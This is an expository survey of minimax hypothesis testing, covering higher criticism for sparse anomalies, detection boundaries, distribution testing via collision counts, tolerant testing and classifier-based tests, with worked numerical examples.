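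The same problem affects tests of whether a regression model has the right form. Escanciano (2009) showed in *On the Lack of Power of Omnibus Specification Tests* that these tests have substantial local power only in a finite-dimensional *principal space*, which the researcher usually does not know. The paper also gives a way to estimate this space for Cramér-von Mises tests, so an analyst can see which departures the test could detect.

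Some newer tests use a *kernel*, a function that measures the similarity of two observations, and their statistics are again weighted sums of squared components. *Finite-Sample Distortion in Kernel Specification Tests* (2025) finds that raising the small weights does not improve power much in weak directions, because estimates of those components are poor, and that a larger sample remains the most effective remedy. Keeping only the leading component can also lose power. In one experiment in *Kernel Two-Sample Testing via Directional Components Analysis* (2025), two samples differed only in location and the difference appeared in the second group of components, so a test restricted to the first group lost most of its power.

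## 1997 to 2004: detecting a few anomalies in a large sample

The sum-of-squares test suits departures spread over many coordinates, while a test based on the largest coordinate suits departures in just one. Many practical problems fall between these extremes. A disease may change the activity of a few dozen genes out of thousands, and a batch of inputs to a machine-learning model may contain a few from an unfamiliar source. In 1997, Ingster found how strong such anomalies must be for any test to detect them. In 2004, David Donoho and Jiashun Jin's *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* gave a simple test that reaches this limit and does not require the number or strength of the anomalies to be known.

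### A sparse normal mixture

Under the null, $n$ independent observations have a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Under the alternative, each observation has a small probability $\varepsilon$ of being an anomaly, with mean $\mu > 0$ instead of 0:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,N(0,1) + \varepsilon\,N(\mu,1).$$

Nobody knows which observations are the anomalies. To describe how rare and how weak they can be, let

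$$\varepsilon = n^{-\beta}, \qquad \mu = \sqrt{2r\log n}.$$

A larger $\beta$ makes anomalies rarer, and a larger $r$ makes them stronger. The largest of $n$ ordinary observations is close to $\sqrt{2\log n}$ when $n$ is large, so a typical anomaly with $r=1$ is about as large as the most extreme ordinary observation. The difficult cases have $\beta$ between 1/2 and 1. If $\beta$ is below 1/2, there are more than $\sqrt n$ anomalies, and the sample mean can be used to detect even shifts that shrink to zero as $n$ grows. If $\beta$ is above 1, the sample usually contains no anomalies.

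This mixture also arises from a worst-case problem. In a follow-up to the 1997 work, Ingster considers all vectors of means that are large by one measure of size but limited by another. Asymptotically, the least favourable prior makes each mean independently 0, $b$ or $-b$. In the sparse cases, nearly all the means are 0.

### The detection boundary

The smallest detectable $r$ is

$$\rho^*(\beta) = \begin{cases} \beta - \tfrac12, & \tfrac12 < \beta \le \tfrac34,\\[2pt] \left(1-\sqrt{1-\beta}\right)^2, & \tfrac34 < \beta < 1. \end{cases}$$

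If $r$ is above this boundary, both error probabilities of the likelihood ratio test approach zero as $n$ grows. If $r$ is below it, the two error probabilities of every test add up to nearly 1. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.6$, there are about 40 anomalies and the boundary is a shift of 1.36 standard deviations. With $\beta = 0.75$, there are about 10 and the boundary rises to 2.15.

Counting large observations shows where the formula comes from. Choose a cutoff $\sqrt{2q\log n}$. Ignoring logarithmic factors, an ordinary observation exceeds it with probability $n^{-q}$, so under the null the count has mean $n^{1-q}$ and standard deviation $n^{(1-q)/2}$. If the cutoff is above $\mu$, about $n^{1-\beta-(\sqrt q-\sqrt r)^2}$ anomalies exceed it. Measured in null standard deviations, the excess is therefore $n^{E}$, with

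$$E = \tfrac12 - \beta + \tfrac q2 - (\sqrt q - \sqrt r)^2 .$$

The count reveals the anomalies if $E$ is positive. $E$ is largest at $q = 4r$, where the cutoff is $2\mu$ and $E = r - (\beta - \tfrac12)$. This gives the formula for $\beta$ up to 3/4. If $r$ is above 1/4, however, $2\mu$ is larger than nearly every ordinary observation in the sample, and moving the cutoff past $\sqrt{2\log n}$ only loses anomalies. The best choice is then $q = 1$, where

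$$E = 1 - \beta - (1-\sqrt r)^2,$$

which is positive when $r$ exceeds $(1-\sqrt{1-\beta})^2$.

For $\beta$ below 3/4, the evidence near the boundary is a slight excess of moderately large values. With 40 anomalies shifted by 1.36, the best cutoff is 2.71. About 33 ordinary observations exceed it, give or take 6, and the anomalies add about 3. When $\beta$ is above 3/4, the most extreme values carry the evidence, and Ingster proves that a test based on the largest observation succeeds whenever any test can. For smaller $\beta$, that test needs a stronger signal than the boundary requires. With 40 anomalies, it needs a shift of 1.58 instead of 1.36.

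To show that no other test does better, we can use the chi-square divergence again. For the whole sample,

$$1+\chi^2 = \left(1+\varepsilon^2(e^{\mu^2}-1)\right)^n ,$$

and $n\varepsilon^2e^{\mu^2} = n^{1-2\beta+2r}$, which vanishes when $r$ is below $\beta-\tfrac12$. For $\beta$ above 3/4 the divergence is too pessimistic, because values near $2\mu$ dominate it even though a sample almost never contains them. Hellinger distance gives such values less weight. Below the boundary, $nH^2$ approaches zero for every $\beta$ between 1/2 and 1, so the power of every test falls to its level.

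### Higher criticism

The best cutoff depends on $r$, which is unknown, so Donoho and Jin tried every cutoff, extending an idea of the statistician John Tukey. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) retells Tukey's story of a young scientist who runs 250 tests and is excited that 11 are significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed standardising the difference between the two numbers, which gives about −0.4 here, and treating a value of 2 or more as evidence that some of the effects are real. He called this second-level test *higher criticism*, a term from biblical scholarship.

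Donoho and Jin's version has four steps:

1. For each observation, compute the p-value $\pi_i = 1-\Phi(X_i)$, the probability that an ordinary observation would be at least as large. If anomalies can be shifted either way, use two-sided p-values.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest: $\pi_{(1)} < \pi_{(2)} < \dots < \pi_{(n)}$.
3. For each $i$ up to $n/2$, compare the proportion of p-values at or below $\pi_{(i)}$, which is $i/n$, with the proportion expected under the null, which is $\pi_{(i)}$:
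$$\mathrm{HC}_i = \sqrt n\,\frac{i/n-\pi_{(i)}}{\sqrt{\pi_{(i)}(1-\pi_{(i)})}} .$$
4. Reject the null if the largest $\mathrm{HC}_i$ is too large.

Trying so many cutoffs raises the threshold only slightly, because the largest score under the null grows only like $\sqrt{2\log\log n}$. Above the detection boundary, the excess at the best cutoff grows like a power of $n$, so it eventually exceeds any threshold of that size. Because the test tries every cutoff, it reaches the boundary without knowing $\beta$ or $r$.

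Under the null, the smallest of $n$ p-values falls below $1/(100n)$ about 1% of the time, which gives it a score of about 10 or more. Donoho and Jin therefore often recommend ignoring p-values below $1/n$. In their simulations, this lowers the threshold for level 0.01 from about 10 to about 4. The threshold for level 0.05 is then 3.22 with 5,000 observations and only 3.30 with 125,000.

### Detecting anomalies and locating them

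A test can be almost certain that a sample contains anomalies without being able to point to one. By Bayes' rule, an observation $x$ is more likely to be an anomaly than not only if $\varepsilon e^{\mu x-\mu^2/2}$ exceeds about 1, which requires

$$x > \frac\mu2\left(1+\frac\beta r\right).$$

If $r$ is below $\beta$, the right side is larger than $\mu$, so most anomalies look more like ordinary observations. With 40 anomalies shifted by 1.36, an observation would have to exceed 4.75 to look more like an anomaly, and the chance that any of the 40 does so is about 1%. When $r=\beta$, which here means a shift of 3.32, the cutoff equals $\mu$. It catches about half of the 40 anomalies and wrongly flags about 4 ordinary observations.

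Above $r=\beta$, the share of anomalies that a good cutoff catches approaches 1 as $n$ grows. According to *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference* (2014), finding every anomaly without a single mistake requires

$$r > \left(1+\sqrt{1-\beta}\right)^2 .$$

This is because the smallest of $n^{1-\beta}$ anomalies is about $\sqrt{2(1-\beta)\log n}$ below $\mu$ and must still exceed the largest ordinary observation. The table gives the three limits, in standard deviations, for 10,000 observations.

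| $\beta$ | Average number of anomalies | Shift to detect | Shift to locate most | Shift to locate all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40 | 1.36 | 3.32 | 7.01 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 2.15 | 3.72 | 6.44 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 2.93 | 4.07 | 5.65 |

Having more anomalies makes detection easier but perfect location harder, because there are more chances for one of them to look ordinary.

Locating a few anomalies is easier. *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* (2025) describes a *discovery boundary*, above which a procedure can reliably identify some anomalies but not all. In the counting argument, anomalies outnumber ordinary observations near $\sqrt{2\log n}$ once $r$ exceeds $(1-\sqrt{1-\beta})^2$. For $\beta$ above 3/4, this threshold is the detection boundary, so in large samples a detectable set of anomalies includes a few that stand out. For smaller $\beta$,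 some values of $r$ allow detection but not reliable identification.

Scientists often screen many measurements with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected proportion of false discoveries among the flagged items. Donoho and Jin describe it as aimed at rare but strong effects. When effects are both rare and weak, the procedure still controls false discoveries but flags very few items, whereas higher criticism tests only whether any effects exist.

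### Other tests with the same boundary

Higher criticism is not the only test that reaches the boundary. Leah Jager and Jon Wellner, in *Goodness-of-fit tests via phi-divergences*, study a family of tests with a parameter $s$. At each cutoff, the tests compare the observed proportion $u$ of small p-values with the expected proportion $v$, and they differ only in how they measure the discrepancy. Setting $s=2$ gives the square of the higher criticism score, up to a constant, and $s=1$ gives a likelihood ratio statistic that Berk and Jones had proposed. At $s=\tfrac12$ the discrepancy is

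$$4\left(1-\sqrt{uv}-\sqrt{(1-u)(1-v)}\right),$$

which is four times the squared Hellinger distance between two coins with probabilities $u$ and $v$ of landing heads.

Jager and Wellner prove that every test with $s$ between −1 and 2 has the same detection boundary. They suggest $s=\tfrac12$ as a compromise, because for any fixed distribution of the data this statistic also converges to the true discrepancy as the sample grows. Higher criticism may not converge when the data contain too many extremely small p-values.

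The boundary also appears in classification. When only a few features are informative, Donoho and Jin use the cutoff with the highest score to select a classifier's features. *Multiclass Classification with Rare Useful Features* (2026) extends this method to many classes. If the number of classes is fixed, or grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of features, the boundary for classification is again $\rho^*(\beta)$.

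### Anomalies that form a block

Anomalies are easier to detect if they have a known kind of pattern. Suppose the data form an $N\times N$ matrix of standard normal noise, and the alternative adds at least $A$ to every entry where some $k$ rows and $k$ columns cross. The rows and columns are unknown and need not be adjacent. Goswami and Mukherjee (2026), in *Sharp minimax risks and phase transitions in sparse submatrix detection*, start from the boundary that Butucea and Ingster found in 2013,

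$$A = \min\left\{\frac{N}{k^2},\; \sqrt{\frac{4\log(N/k)}{k}}\right\}.$$

Summing all the matrix entries detects a block if $A$ is well above $N/k^2$, because the block adds $k^2A$ to a sum whose standard deviation is $N$. The other limit comes from the *scan test*, which finds the $k\times k$ block with the largest total.

For a $20\times20$ block in a $1{,}000\times1{,}000$ matrix, the formula gives a boundary of 0.88. If the same 400 anomalies were scattered among the million entries, the boundary would be 1.35. But the scan test must search about $10^{83}$ possible blocks. In *Minimax optimal submatrix detection*, Knight and Chhor (2026) describe a 2015 result of Ma and Wu that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a slow algorithm can detect some blocks that no fast algorithm can.

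Butucea and Ingster's boundary requires a particular balance between the sizes of the block and the matrix. Knight and Chhor found the rate for blocks and matrices of any size. In the square case, the smallest detectable $A$ satisfies

$$A^2 \asymp \min\left\{\frac1k\log\!\left(1+\frac{N}{k^2}\log\!\left(e\tbinom Nk\right)\right),\; \frac{N}{k^2}\log\!\left(1+\frac{N}{k^2}\right)\right\}.$$

They also give a test that achieves this rate without knowing the size of the block.

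Goswami and Mukherjee show how quickly the worst-case risk changes around the boundary. Above it, the risk falls to zero roughly exponentially in a power of $k$. Below it, the risk approaches 1 much more slowly, like a power of $k$. At the boundary, if $k$ stays fixed while the matrix grows, the risk approaches 1/2 for a block of any size and $1/2^k$ for $k$ scattered anomalies. The limits differ because each scattered anomaly has an even chance of exceeding the largest ordinary observation, and a miss requires all $k$ to fall short, whereas a block has only one such chance, through its total.

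### Finite samples, uncertain nulls and dependence

The detection boundary is exact only in the limit as $n$ grows, and close to the boundary $n$ must be enormous for the limit to be a good approximation. At $\beta=0.6$ and $r=0.15$, which is 0.05 above the boundary, the excess at the best cutoff grows like $n^{0.05}$, so doubling it takes about a million times as many observations. With 10,000 observations and 40 anomalies exactly at the boundary, the covariance bound limits the power of any level-0.05 test to 0.30. If the shift is increased to 2.5, higher criticism has power of at least about 0.65. A test based on the largest observation has power 0.69, so its asymptotic disadvantage need not matter in a sample of this size.

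The p-values must also be correct, which requires knowing the null precisely. Suppose there are no anomalies, but the noise has a standard deviation of 1.05 instead of 1. Among 10,000 observations, the expected number above 1.5 is 766 instead of 668. That excess is 3.9 standard deviations, above the higher criticism threshold of about 3.2, so the test raises a false alarm more often than not.

The usual theoretical null often fits gene data poorly, so Donoho and Jin rescaled the scores of 3,571 genes from leukaemia patients using their observed mean and standard deviation. The higher criticism score was 6.1, and simulations from a normal null gave a p-value of about 0.00005. When they instead estimated the null by shuffling the data, the p-value was about 0.01. Both values suggest a real effect, but they differ by a factor of about 200.

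Dependence between observations can cause similar problems. If every pair of 10,000 observations has a correlation of 0.01, the shared noise moves all of them together, and higher criticism with its usual threshold raises a false alarm at least a third of the time. But if the correlations are known, a modified test can use them to perform better, as Hall and Jin (2010) show in *Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise*.

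Setting the right threshold under dependence is a separate problem, which Qiu (2025), in *Asymptotics of higher criticism via Gaussian approximation*, describes as largely open. Qiu derives the null distribution of higher criticism for some kinds of weakly dependent data, including t-statistics, by leaving out the less extreme cutoffs, which slightly reduces power when anomalies are moderately rare. Earlier work left out a wide range of the most extreme cutoffs, which severely reduces power when anomalies are very rare.

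## From 2000: sample sizes for discrete data, approximate nulls and chosen error rates

Ingster fixed the sample size and asked how far from the null an alternative must be for a test to detect it. Around 2000, computer scientists instead fixed the distance and asked how many samples are enough to detect an alternative. They mostly studied data that fall into many categories and wanted guarantees for finite samples.

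Canonne (2024), in *Topics and Techniques in Distribution Testing*, traces the field to a 1998 paper by Goldreich and colleagues. In 2000, Goldreich and Ron studied how to test whether a distribution is uniform, because they needed to check whether a random walk on a network had reached its long-run distribution. The usual formulation has $k$ categories and assumes nothing about the unknown distribution. A test must keep the null with probability at least 2/3 if it is true, and reject it with probability at least 2/3 if the total variation distance (TV) from the null is at least $\varepsilon$. The 2/3 is arbitrary, since repeating the test on separate samples and taking the majority result can bring the probability as close to 1 as desired. The test needs no smoothness condition, because with finitely many categories the alternatives cannot differ from the null on ever finer scales.

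We can test any null by estimating the whole distribution and measuring the estimate's distance from the null. This takes about $k/\varepsilon^2$ samples, so the interesting question is whether fewer would be enough for a test.

### Counting repeats

Let the null be that all $k$ categories are equally likely. Goldreich and Ron's test counts the pairs of draws that match. Two draws from a distribution with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_k$ match with probability

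$$\sum_i p_i^2 = \frac1k + \sum_i\left(p_i-\frac1k\right)^2 .$$

The probability of a match equals $1/k$ for the uniform distribution and is larger for every other one. At TV distance $\varepsilon$ from uniform, the differences $|p_i - 1/k|$ add up to $2\varepsilon$, so by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality their squares add up to at least $4\varepsilon^2/k$. The probability of a match is then at least $(1+4\varepsilon^2)/k$.

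A sample of $n$ draws contains about $n^2/2$ pairs. Under the null, the number of matches has mean $n^2/2k$ and a standard deviation of about the square root of that. The alternative adds at least $4\varepsilon^2\cdot n^2/2k$ matches, which in standard deviations is

$$\frac{4\varepsilon^2 n}{\sqrt{2k}} .$$

The test therefore works once $n$ is a large enough multiple of $\sqrt k/\varepsilon^2$.

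With a million categories and $\varepsilon=0.1$, testing needs 100,000 samples and learning the distribution needs 100,000,000, up to constants. With 100,000 draws, the uniform distribution produces 5,000 matches on average, with a standard deviation of 71. If half of the categories are 20% more likely than under the null and the other half 20% less likely, the average rises to 5,200. The test at level 0.05 detects this difference with probability about 0.88, even though more than 90% of the categories never appear in the sample.

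A rough calculation of the variance, which Canonne gives before the sharp one, suggests that this test needs $\sqrt k/\varepsilon^4$ samples. Paninski (2008), in *A coincidence-based test for uniformity given very sparsely-sampled discrete data*, reached $\sqrt k/\varepsilon^2$ with a related test that counts the categories seen exactly once. *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (2016) later showed that the original test also needs only $\sqrt k/\varepsilon^2$ samples, up to a constant.

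A very poor estimate of the distribution can still give a good test. *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* (2017) analyses the TV distance between the observed frequencies and the uniform distribution. When there are fewer draws than categories, this distance is the proportion of categories that never appear. In the example, it averages 0.90484 under the null and 0.90502 under the alternative, far from the true distances of 0 and 0.1. But its standard deviation is only 0.00007, so the two averages are 2.8 standard deviations apart.

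### Why fewer draws are not enough

Suppose the alternative is uniform on a randomly chosen half of the categories, so its TV distance from the uniform null is 0.5. If no category repeats in the sample, all lists of distinct categories are equally likely under both the null and the mixture of alternatives, so only repeats can help a test distinguish the two. In 100 draws from a million categories there are 4,950 pairs, so the probability of any repeat is about 0.005 under the null and 0.01 under the mixture. The two error probabilities of any test therefore add up to at least 0.99.

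With 5,000 draws, the expected number of matching pairs is 12.5 under the null and 25 under the alternative. Rejecting the null when there are 20 or more matching pairs gives a level of about 0.03 and power of about 0.87. A useful test needs on the order of $\sqrt k$ draws, for the same reason that a group of 23 people probably contains two with the same birthday.

For smaller distances, Paninski applied the random-sign argument to pairs of categories, with one member of each pair more likely than under the null and the other less likely. The argument shows that no test can reliably detect the difference when $n$ is much smaller than $\sqrt k/\varepsilon^2$. With a million categories, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 10,000 draws, no test at level 0.05 can guarantee power above 0.15.

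### Two unknown distributions

If the null is that two samples come from the same unknown distribution, Canonne gives the number of draws needed from each as

$$\frac{k^{2/3}}{\varepsilon^{4/3}} + \frac{\sqrt k}{\varepsilon^2},$$

up to constants. *Testing with Non-identically Distributed Samples* (2023) recounts that the first upper bound, from 2001, was $k^{2/3}\log k/\varepsilon^{8/3}$, and that Chan and colleagues later found the exact rate. For a million categories and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the two terms are about 215,000 and 100,000. The $k^{2/3}$ term is the larger one whenever $\varepsilon$ exceeds $k^{-1/4}$, which is 0.03 here.

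A rough calculation shows where $k^{2/3}$ comes from. Suppose both distributions put half of their probability on the same $n$ heavy categories, and the other half on light categories with probabilities near $1/k$. The light categories may be the same for the two distributions or entirely different. They produce about $n^2/k$ matches between the samples if they are the same, and none if they are different. The heavy categories produce about $n$ matches, with random variation of about $\sqrt n$. The light matches stand out only if $n^2/k$ exceeds $\sqrt n$, which means $n > k^{2/3}$. Someone who knew the null could ignore matches in the heavy categories, but here a heavy category typically appears once or not at all, so one can't tell from the data which categories are heavy.

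Not knowing which categories are possible similarly increases the number of draws needed. *Generalized Uniformity Testing* (Batu and Canonne, 2017) tests the null that a distribution is uniform on some unknown set $S$ of categories. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, this takes about $|S|^{2/3}$ draws, compared with $\sqrt{|S|}$ when $S$ is known.

### Some nulls are easier to test than others

A test of uniformity can be turned into a test of any other known null. Suppose the null gives three categories probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If we split the first category into two and toss a coin to decide which half each of its draws goes to, the four resulting categories are equally likely under the null. Splitting also leaves the TV distance between the null and any alternative unchanged. Goldreich showed in 2016 that a version of this works for every null, so no null on $k$ categories is harder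 to test than the uniform one, up to a constant factor.

Many are much easier. In 2014, Gregory Valiant and Paul Valiant found the sample size for each individual null. Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2018), in *Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Multinomials*, summarise it as roughly

$$n \approx \frac{V}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad V = \Big(\sum_i p_i^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2},$$

where the $p_i$ are now the null probabilities. For the uniform null, $V=\sqrt k$. If the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on without end, $V$ is about 2.2, so testing a null with infinitely many categories takes about as many draws as testing whether a coin is fair. A null on a million categories in which the $i$-th most common has probability proportional to $1/i$, as word frequencies roughly do, has $V$ of about 360, compared with 1,000 for the uniform null.

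The exact theorem, in Balakrishnan and Wasserman's 2019 paper, leaves the most common category and a small tail of rare ones out of the sum. This matters for very concentrated nulls. If the null always produces the same category, a single draw from any other category refutes it, and 30 draws detect an alternative at distance 0.1 with probability 0.96. The critical radius is then of order $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. Chhor and Carpentier (2020), in *Sharp Local Minimax Rates for Goodness-of-Fit Testing*, extend the theory to other distances. For Euclidean distance, they construct nulls whose radius shrinks at any chosen rate between $1/n$ and $1/\sqrt n$.

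The best-known test for categories, Pearson's chi-square test, does badly when many categories are rare. For each category it squares the difference between the observed count $X_i$ and the expected count $np_i$, and divides by $np_i$. If a category has probability one in a billion and there are 10,000 draws, a single observation in it adds 100,000 to the statistic. Such accidents make the statistic so variable that it hides real departures. Balakrishnan and Wasserman propose

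$$\sum_i \frac{(X_i-np_i)^2-X_i}{\max\{p_i,\,1/k\}},$$

which limits the weight of any category. A rare category seen once now adds almost nothing, because $1^2-1=0$, while one seen twice adds to the total, so the test again relies on repeats. Its worst-case rate over all nulls is the best possible, which is not true of Pearson's test or the likelihood ratio test that textbooks recommend for such data. To do as well as possible for each individual null, Valiant and Valiant divide by $p_i^{2/3}$ instead and test the rare categories separately.

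### When the null is only approximately true

All these tests check whether the null is exactly right, and real nulls almost never are. If there are a million categories, and half are 2% more likely than under the null and the rest 2% less likely, the TV distance is only 0.01, but the matching-pairs test will usually reject the null with a sample of 12 million. That rejection is correct, but the difference it detects may be too small to interest anyone.

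*Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (Kania, Manole and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from particle physics. Physicists look for new particles by testing whether collision data fit the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles and forces. They can only approximate the model's predictions by simulation, so a rejection might mean new physics or an imperfect simulator. They would like a test that allows for simulation errors of a known size.

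In *tolerant testing*, the null contains every distribution within distance $\varepsilon_0$ of the reference, and the alternative contains every distribution at distance $\varepsilon_1$ or more. The alternatives therefore surround the null on all sides. Huber's robust tests also used neighbourhoods, but their alternative was a neighbourhood of one known distribution.

Counting matches is a poor tolerant test. Moving 1% of the probability onto one of a million categories changes the distribution by 0.01 in TV but makes a match about 100 times as likely. Spreading a TV change of 0.1 evenly over all the categories makes a match only 4% more likely. The test adds up squared differences, so the small change concentrated in one category affects it far more than the larger change spread over all of them.

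Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, correct for this by giving less weight to categories where the difference appears to be large. Their test needs at most about

$$\frac{\sqrt k}{\varepsilon_1^2} + k\cdot\max\left\{\frac{\varepsilon_0}{\varepsilon_1^2},\left(\frac{\varepsilon_0}{\varepsilon_1^2}\right)^{\!2}\right\}$$

samples. They also prove that no test can do better, except that the second term might be smaller by a factor of up to $\log k$. The table gives the formula's values for a million categories and $\varepsilon_1=0.1$, ignoring constants.

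| Tolerated distance $\varepsilon_0$ | Samples |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 200,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,100,000 |
| 0.05 | 25,100,000 |

The sample size stays of the same order for tolerances up to $\varepsilon_0 = \min\{1/\sqrt k,\ \varepsilon_1/k^{1/4}\}$, which is 0.001 here and ten times what earlier tests were known to tolerate. Beyond that, the required sample size rises quickly. When $\varepsilon_0$ is half of $\varepsilon_1$, the best possible sample size is of order $k/(\varepsilon_1^2\log k)$, or about 7 million in this example. Learning the whole distribution takes only $\log k$ times as many samples, so testing loses most of its advantage over learning.

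### Why tolerance is expensive

Two distributions can produce almost the same pattern of repeats even when one is twice as far from uniform as the other. In the first, half the categories have probability $1.5/k$ and half have $0.5/k$, so the TV distance from uniform is 0.25. In the second, an eighth of the categories have probability 0, an eighth have $2/k$ and the rest have $1/k$, so the distance is 0.125. The sum of the squared probabilities is $1.25/k$ for both, so matching pairs are equally common under the two distributions. The sums of the cubes also agree, so matching triples are as common under one as under the other.

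The two distributions first differ in how often four draws match. With a million categories and 100,000 draws, the expected number of matching sets of four is 10.7 for one and 11.5 for the other, a difference well within random variation. If the categories are labelled at random, the labels don't help to tell the distributions apart.

More elaborate constructions make more of these sums agree. Kania and colleagues explain how far this can go by relating it to the approximation of $|x|$ by polynomials, which is relevant because the TV distance is a sum of absolute values. Suppose two distributions on the interval from −1 to 1 have the same first $L$ moments (the averages of $x$, $x^2$ and so on up to $x^L$). The largest possible difference between their averages of $|x|$ is twice the error of the best approximation to $|x|$ by a polynomial of degree $L$. Polynomials fit the corner of $|x|$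 at zero badly, and Bernstein showed in 1912 that the error is about $0.28/L$. Because the error shrinks this slowly, matching around $\log k$ moments is enough to defeat every test while still leaving a substantial difference in TV distance.

### Three regimes

Kania and colleagues restate these results in terms of the gap $\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_0$ that a test can detect with a given sample. With at least as many observations as categories, and ignoring logarithmic factors, it is

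$$\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_0 \;\asymp\; \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\cdot\begin{cases} k^{1/4}, & \varepsilon_0 \le 1/\sqrt n,\\[2pt] k^{1/4}\,(\sqrt n\,\varepsilon_0)^{1/2}, & 1/\sqrt n \le \varepsilon_0 \le \sqrt{k/n},\\[2pt] k^{1/2}, & \varepsilon_0 \approx \sqrt{k/n}. \end{cases}$$

For 10,000 categories and a million observations, the gap is about 0.01 when the tolerated distance is at most 0.001. It widens to 0.03 when the tolerated distance is 0.01, and to 0.1 when the tolerated distance is 0.1. At that point, no test can do better than one that estimates the distance to the reference distribution and compares the estimate with $\varepsilon_0$.

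The same three regimes appear for smooth densities in one dimension. With a bounded slope and a million observations, the gap grows from 0.004 to 0.01 as the tolerated distance rises from 0.001 to 0.01, again ignoring constants.

The choice of test also matters more for a tolerant null than for an exact one. Suppose the data are $d$ normal coordinates $y_i$ and distance is the sum of the absolute values of their means. When the null is exact, tests based on the sum of squares and on the sum of $|y_i|$ have the same rate. But the sum of squares keeps that rate only for tolerated distances up to about $d^{1/4}/\sqrt n$, while the sum of absolute values keeps it up to $d^{1/2}/\sqrt n$, which is ten times as far with 10,000 coordinates. This is because the tolerant null allows a few large means, which add much more variation to the squares than to the absolute values.

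If distance is instead the Euclidean length of the mean vector, there is no corner and no intermediate regime. The detectable gap stays at about $d^{1/4}/\sqrt n$ for small tolerances, then shrinks as the tolerated length grows. It shrinks because the data determine the squared length to within about $\sqrt d/n$, and the longer the vector, the smaller the error in length that this produces.

### Choosing the two error rates separately

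A detector that runs every day may need a false-alarm rate of 0.001, while a miss probability of 0.05 is acceptable. Most lower bounds on sample size cannot reflect this difference, because they rely on total variation distance, which limits only the sum of the two error probabilities. They are therefore the same for error rates of 0.05 and 0.05 as for 0.001 and 0.099.

*High-Confidence Minimax Testing with Prescribed Errors*, which Kim published in July 2026, uses Kullback-Leibler divergence instead. The divergence of $Q_0$ from $Q_1$ is the average of the log likelihood ratio $\log(q_0/q_1)$ under $Q_0$, and it generally changes when the two distributions are swapped. Replacing the data by a test's decision cannot increase it. If the test has a false-alarm probability of at most $\alpha$ and a miss probability of at most $\beta$, its decision is a coin that lands on "reject" with probability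 at most $\alpha$ under the mixture of nulls and at least $1-\beta$ under the mixture of alternatives. Adding the divergences between these coins in both directions gives

$$J = (1-\alpha-\beta)\,\log\frac{(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)}{\alpha\beta} .$$

The divergences between the two mixtures must therefore add up to at least $J$, or no test can meet both targets. For the random-sign mixture on $k$ categories, Kim shows that they add up to at most a constant times $n^2\varepsilon^4/k$. Together with a simpler bound for a single alternative and a test that matches both, this gives a critical radius of order

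$$\max\left\{\left(\frac{kJ}{n^2}\right)^{\!1/4},\ \left(\frac Jn\right)^{\!1/2}\right\},$$

as long as this is below 1 and $\alpha+\beta$ is not close to 1. The term with $k$ is the larger one whenever $k$ exceeds $J$. The required sample size is then proportional to $\sqrt J$.

With both error rates at 0.05, $J$ is 5.3. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.001 while leaving $\beta$ at 0.05 raises $J$ to 9.35, which means about a third more samples when $k$ is large. Rates of 0.001 and 0.099 also sum to 0.1, but they give a $J$ of 8.2.

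These figures omit constants, which can depend slightly on the error rates. For the matching-pairs test with a million categories and $\varepsilon=0.1$, a normal approximation gives about 118,000 draws when both error rates are 0.05 and 169,000, or 43% more, when only $\alpha$ is lowered to 0.001.

Strict error rates are cheaper here than the majority-vote argument suggests. To bring both error probabilities from 1/3 down to one in a million, Canonne's version of the vote uses 249 separate samples. The best tests, as *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* shows, need a number of draws of order

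$$\frac{\sqrt{k\log(1/\delta)}+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

for error probability $\delta$, which for large $k$ is an increase of only about 3.5 times. Pooling all the draws is much better than splitting them up, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size and splitting throws away every pair whose members are in different groups.

### Testing with a classifier

People often compare two complicated samples by training a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier does better than chance on held-out data, the distributions must differ. Jerome Friedman described the idea in 2004, and physicists used a version of it in the discovery of the Higgs boson. In *Minimax optimal testing via classification*, Gerber, Han and Polyanskiy (2023) asked how much power is lost by testing this way.

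The test uses half of each sample to choose a set $S$ of data values that the classifier assigns to the first distribution. It then compares how often the remaining observations from each sample fall in $S$. It therefore uses only which distribution each observation favours, whereas the likelihood ratio test would also use how strongly. Gerber and colleagues prove that some test of this kind still achieves the best possible rate for smooth densities, for normal coordinates under a smoothness condition, and for discrete distributions in which no category has probability above a constant times $1/k$. For arbitrary discrete distributions, the known classifier tests lose logarithmic factors in some cases.

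The classifier itself can be very inaccurate. For example, one distribution might be uniform over a million categories, and the other 20% higher on half of them and 20% lower on the rest. A simple classifier assigns each category to the distribution whose training sample contained it more often, and breaks ties at random. With 200,000 training draws from each distribution, it classifies about 50.2% of new draws correctly. With another 200,000 draws from each, a test at level 0.05 detects this slight advantage over chance about two thirds of the time.

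The most accurate classifier is not always the best one for testing. Gerber and colleagues show that the number of held-out observations needed is of order

$$\frac{1}{g}\left(1+\frac{\tau}{g}\right),$$

where $g$ is the difference between the two probabilities of $S$, and $\tau$ is an upper limit on the variance of whether a single observation falls in $S$. Suppose $S$ has probability 0.505 under one distribution and 0.495 under the other. Then $g=0.01$, $\tau$ is about 0.25 and the formula gives 2,600. If the probabilities are 0.01 and 0, $g$ is the same but $\tau$ is only about 0.01, and the formula gives 200. Both classifiers have the same average accuracy, 50.5%, but the one that picks out a rare set needs far fewer observations. In some of the problems they study, the best rate requires an unbalanced classifier of this kind.

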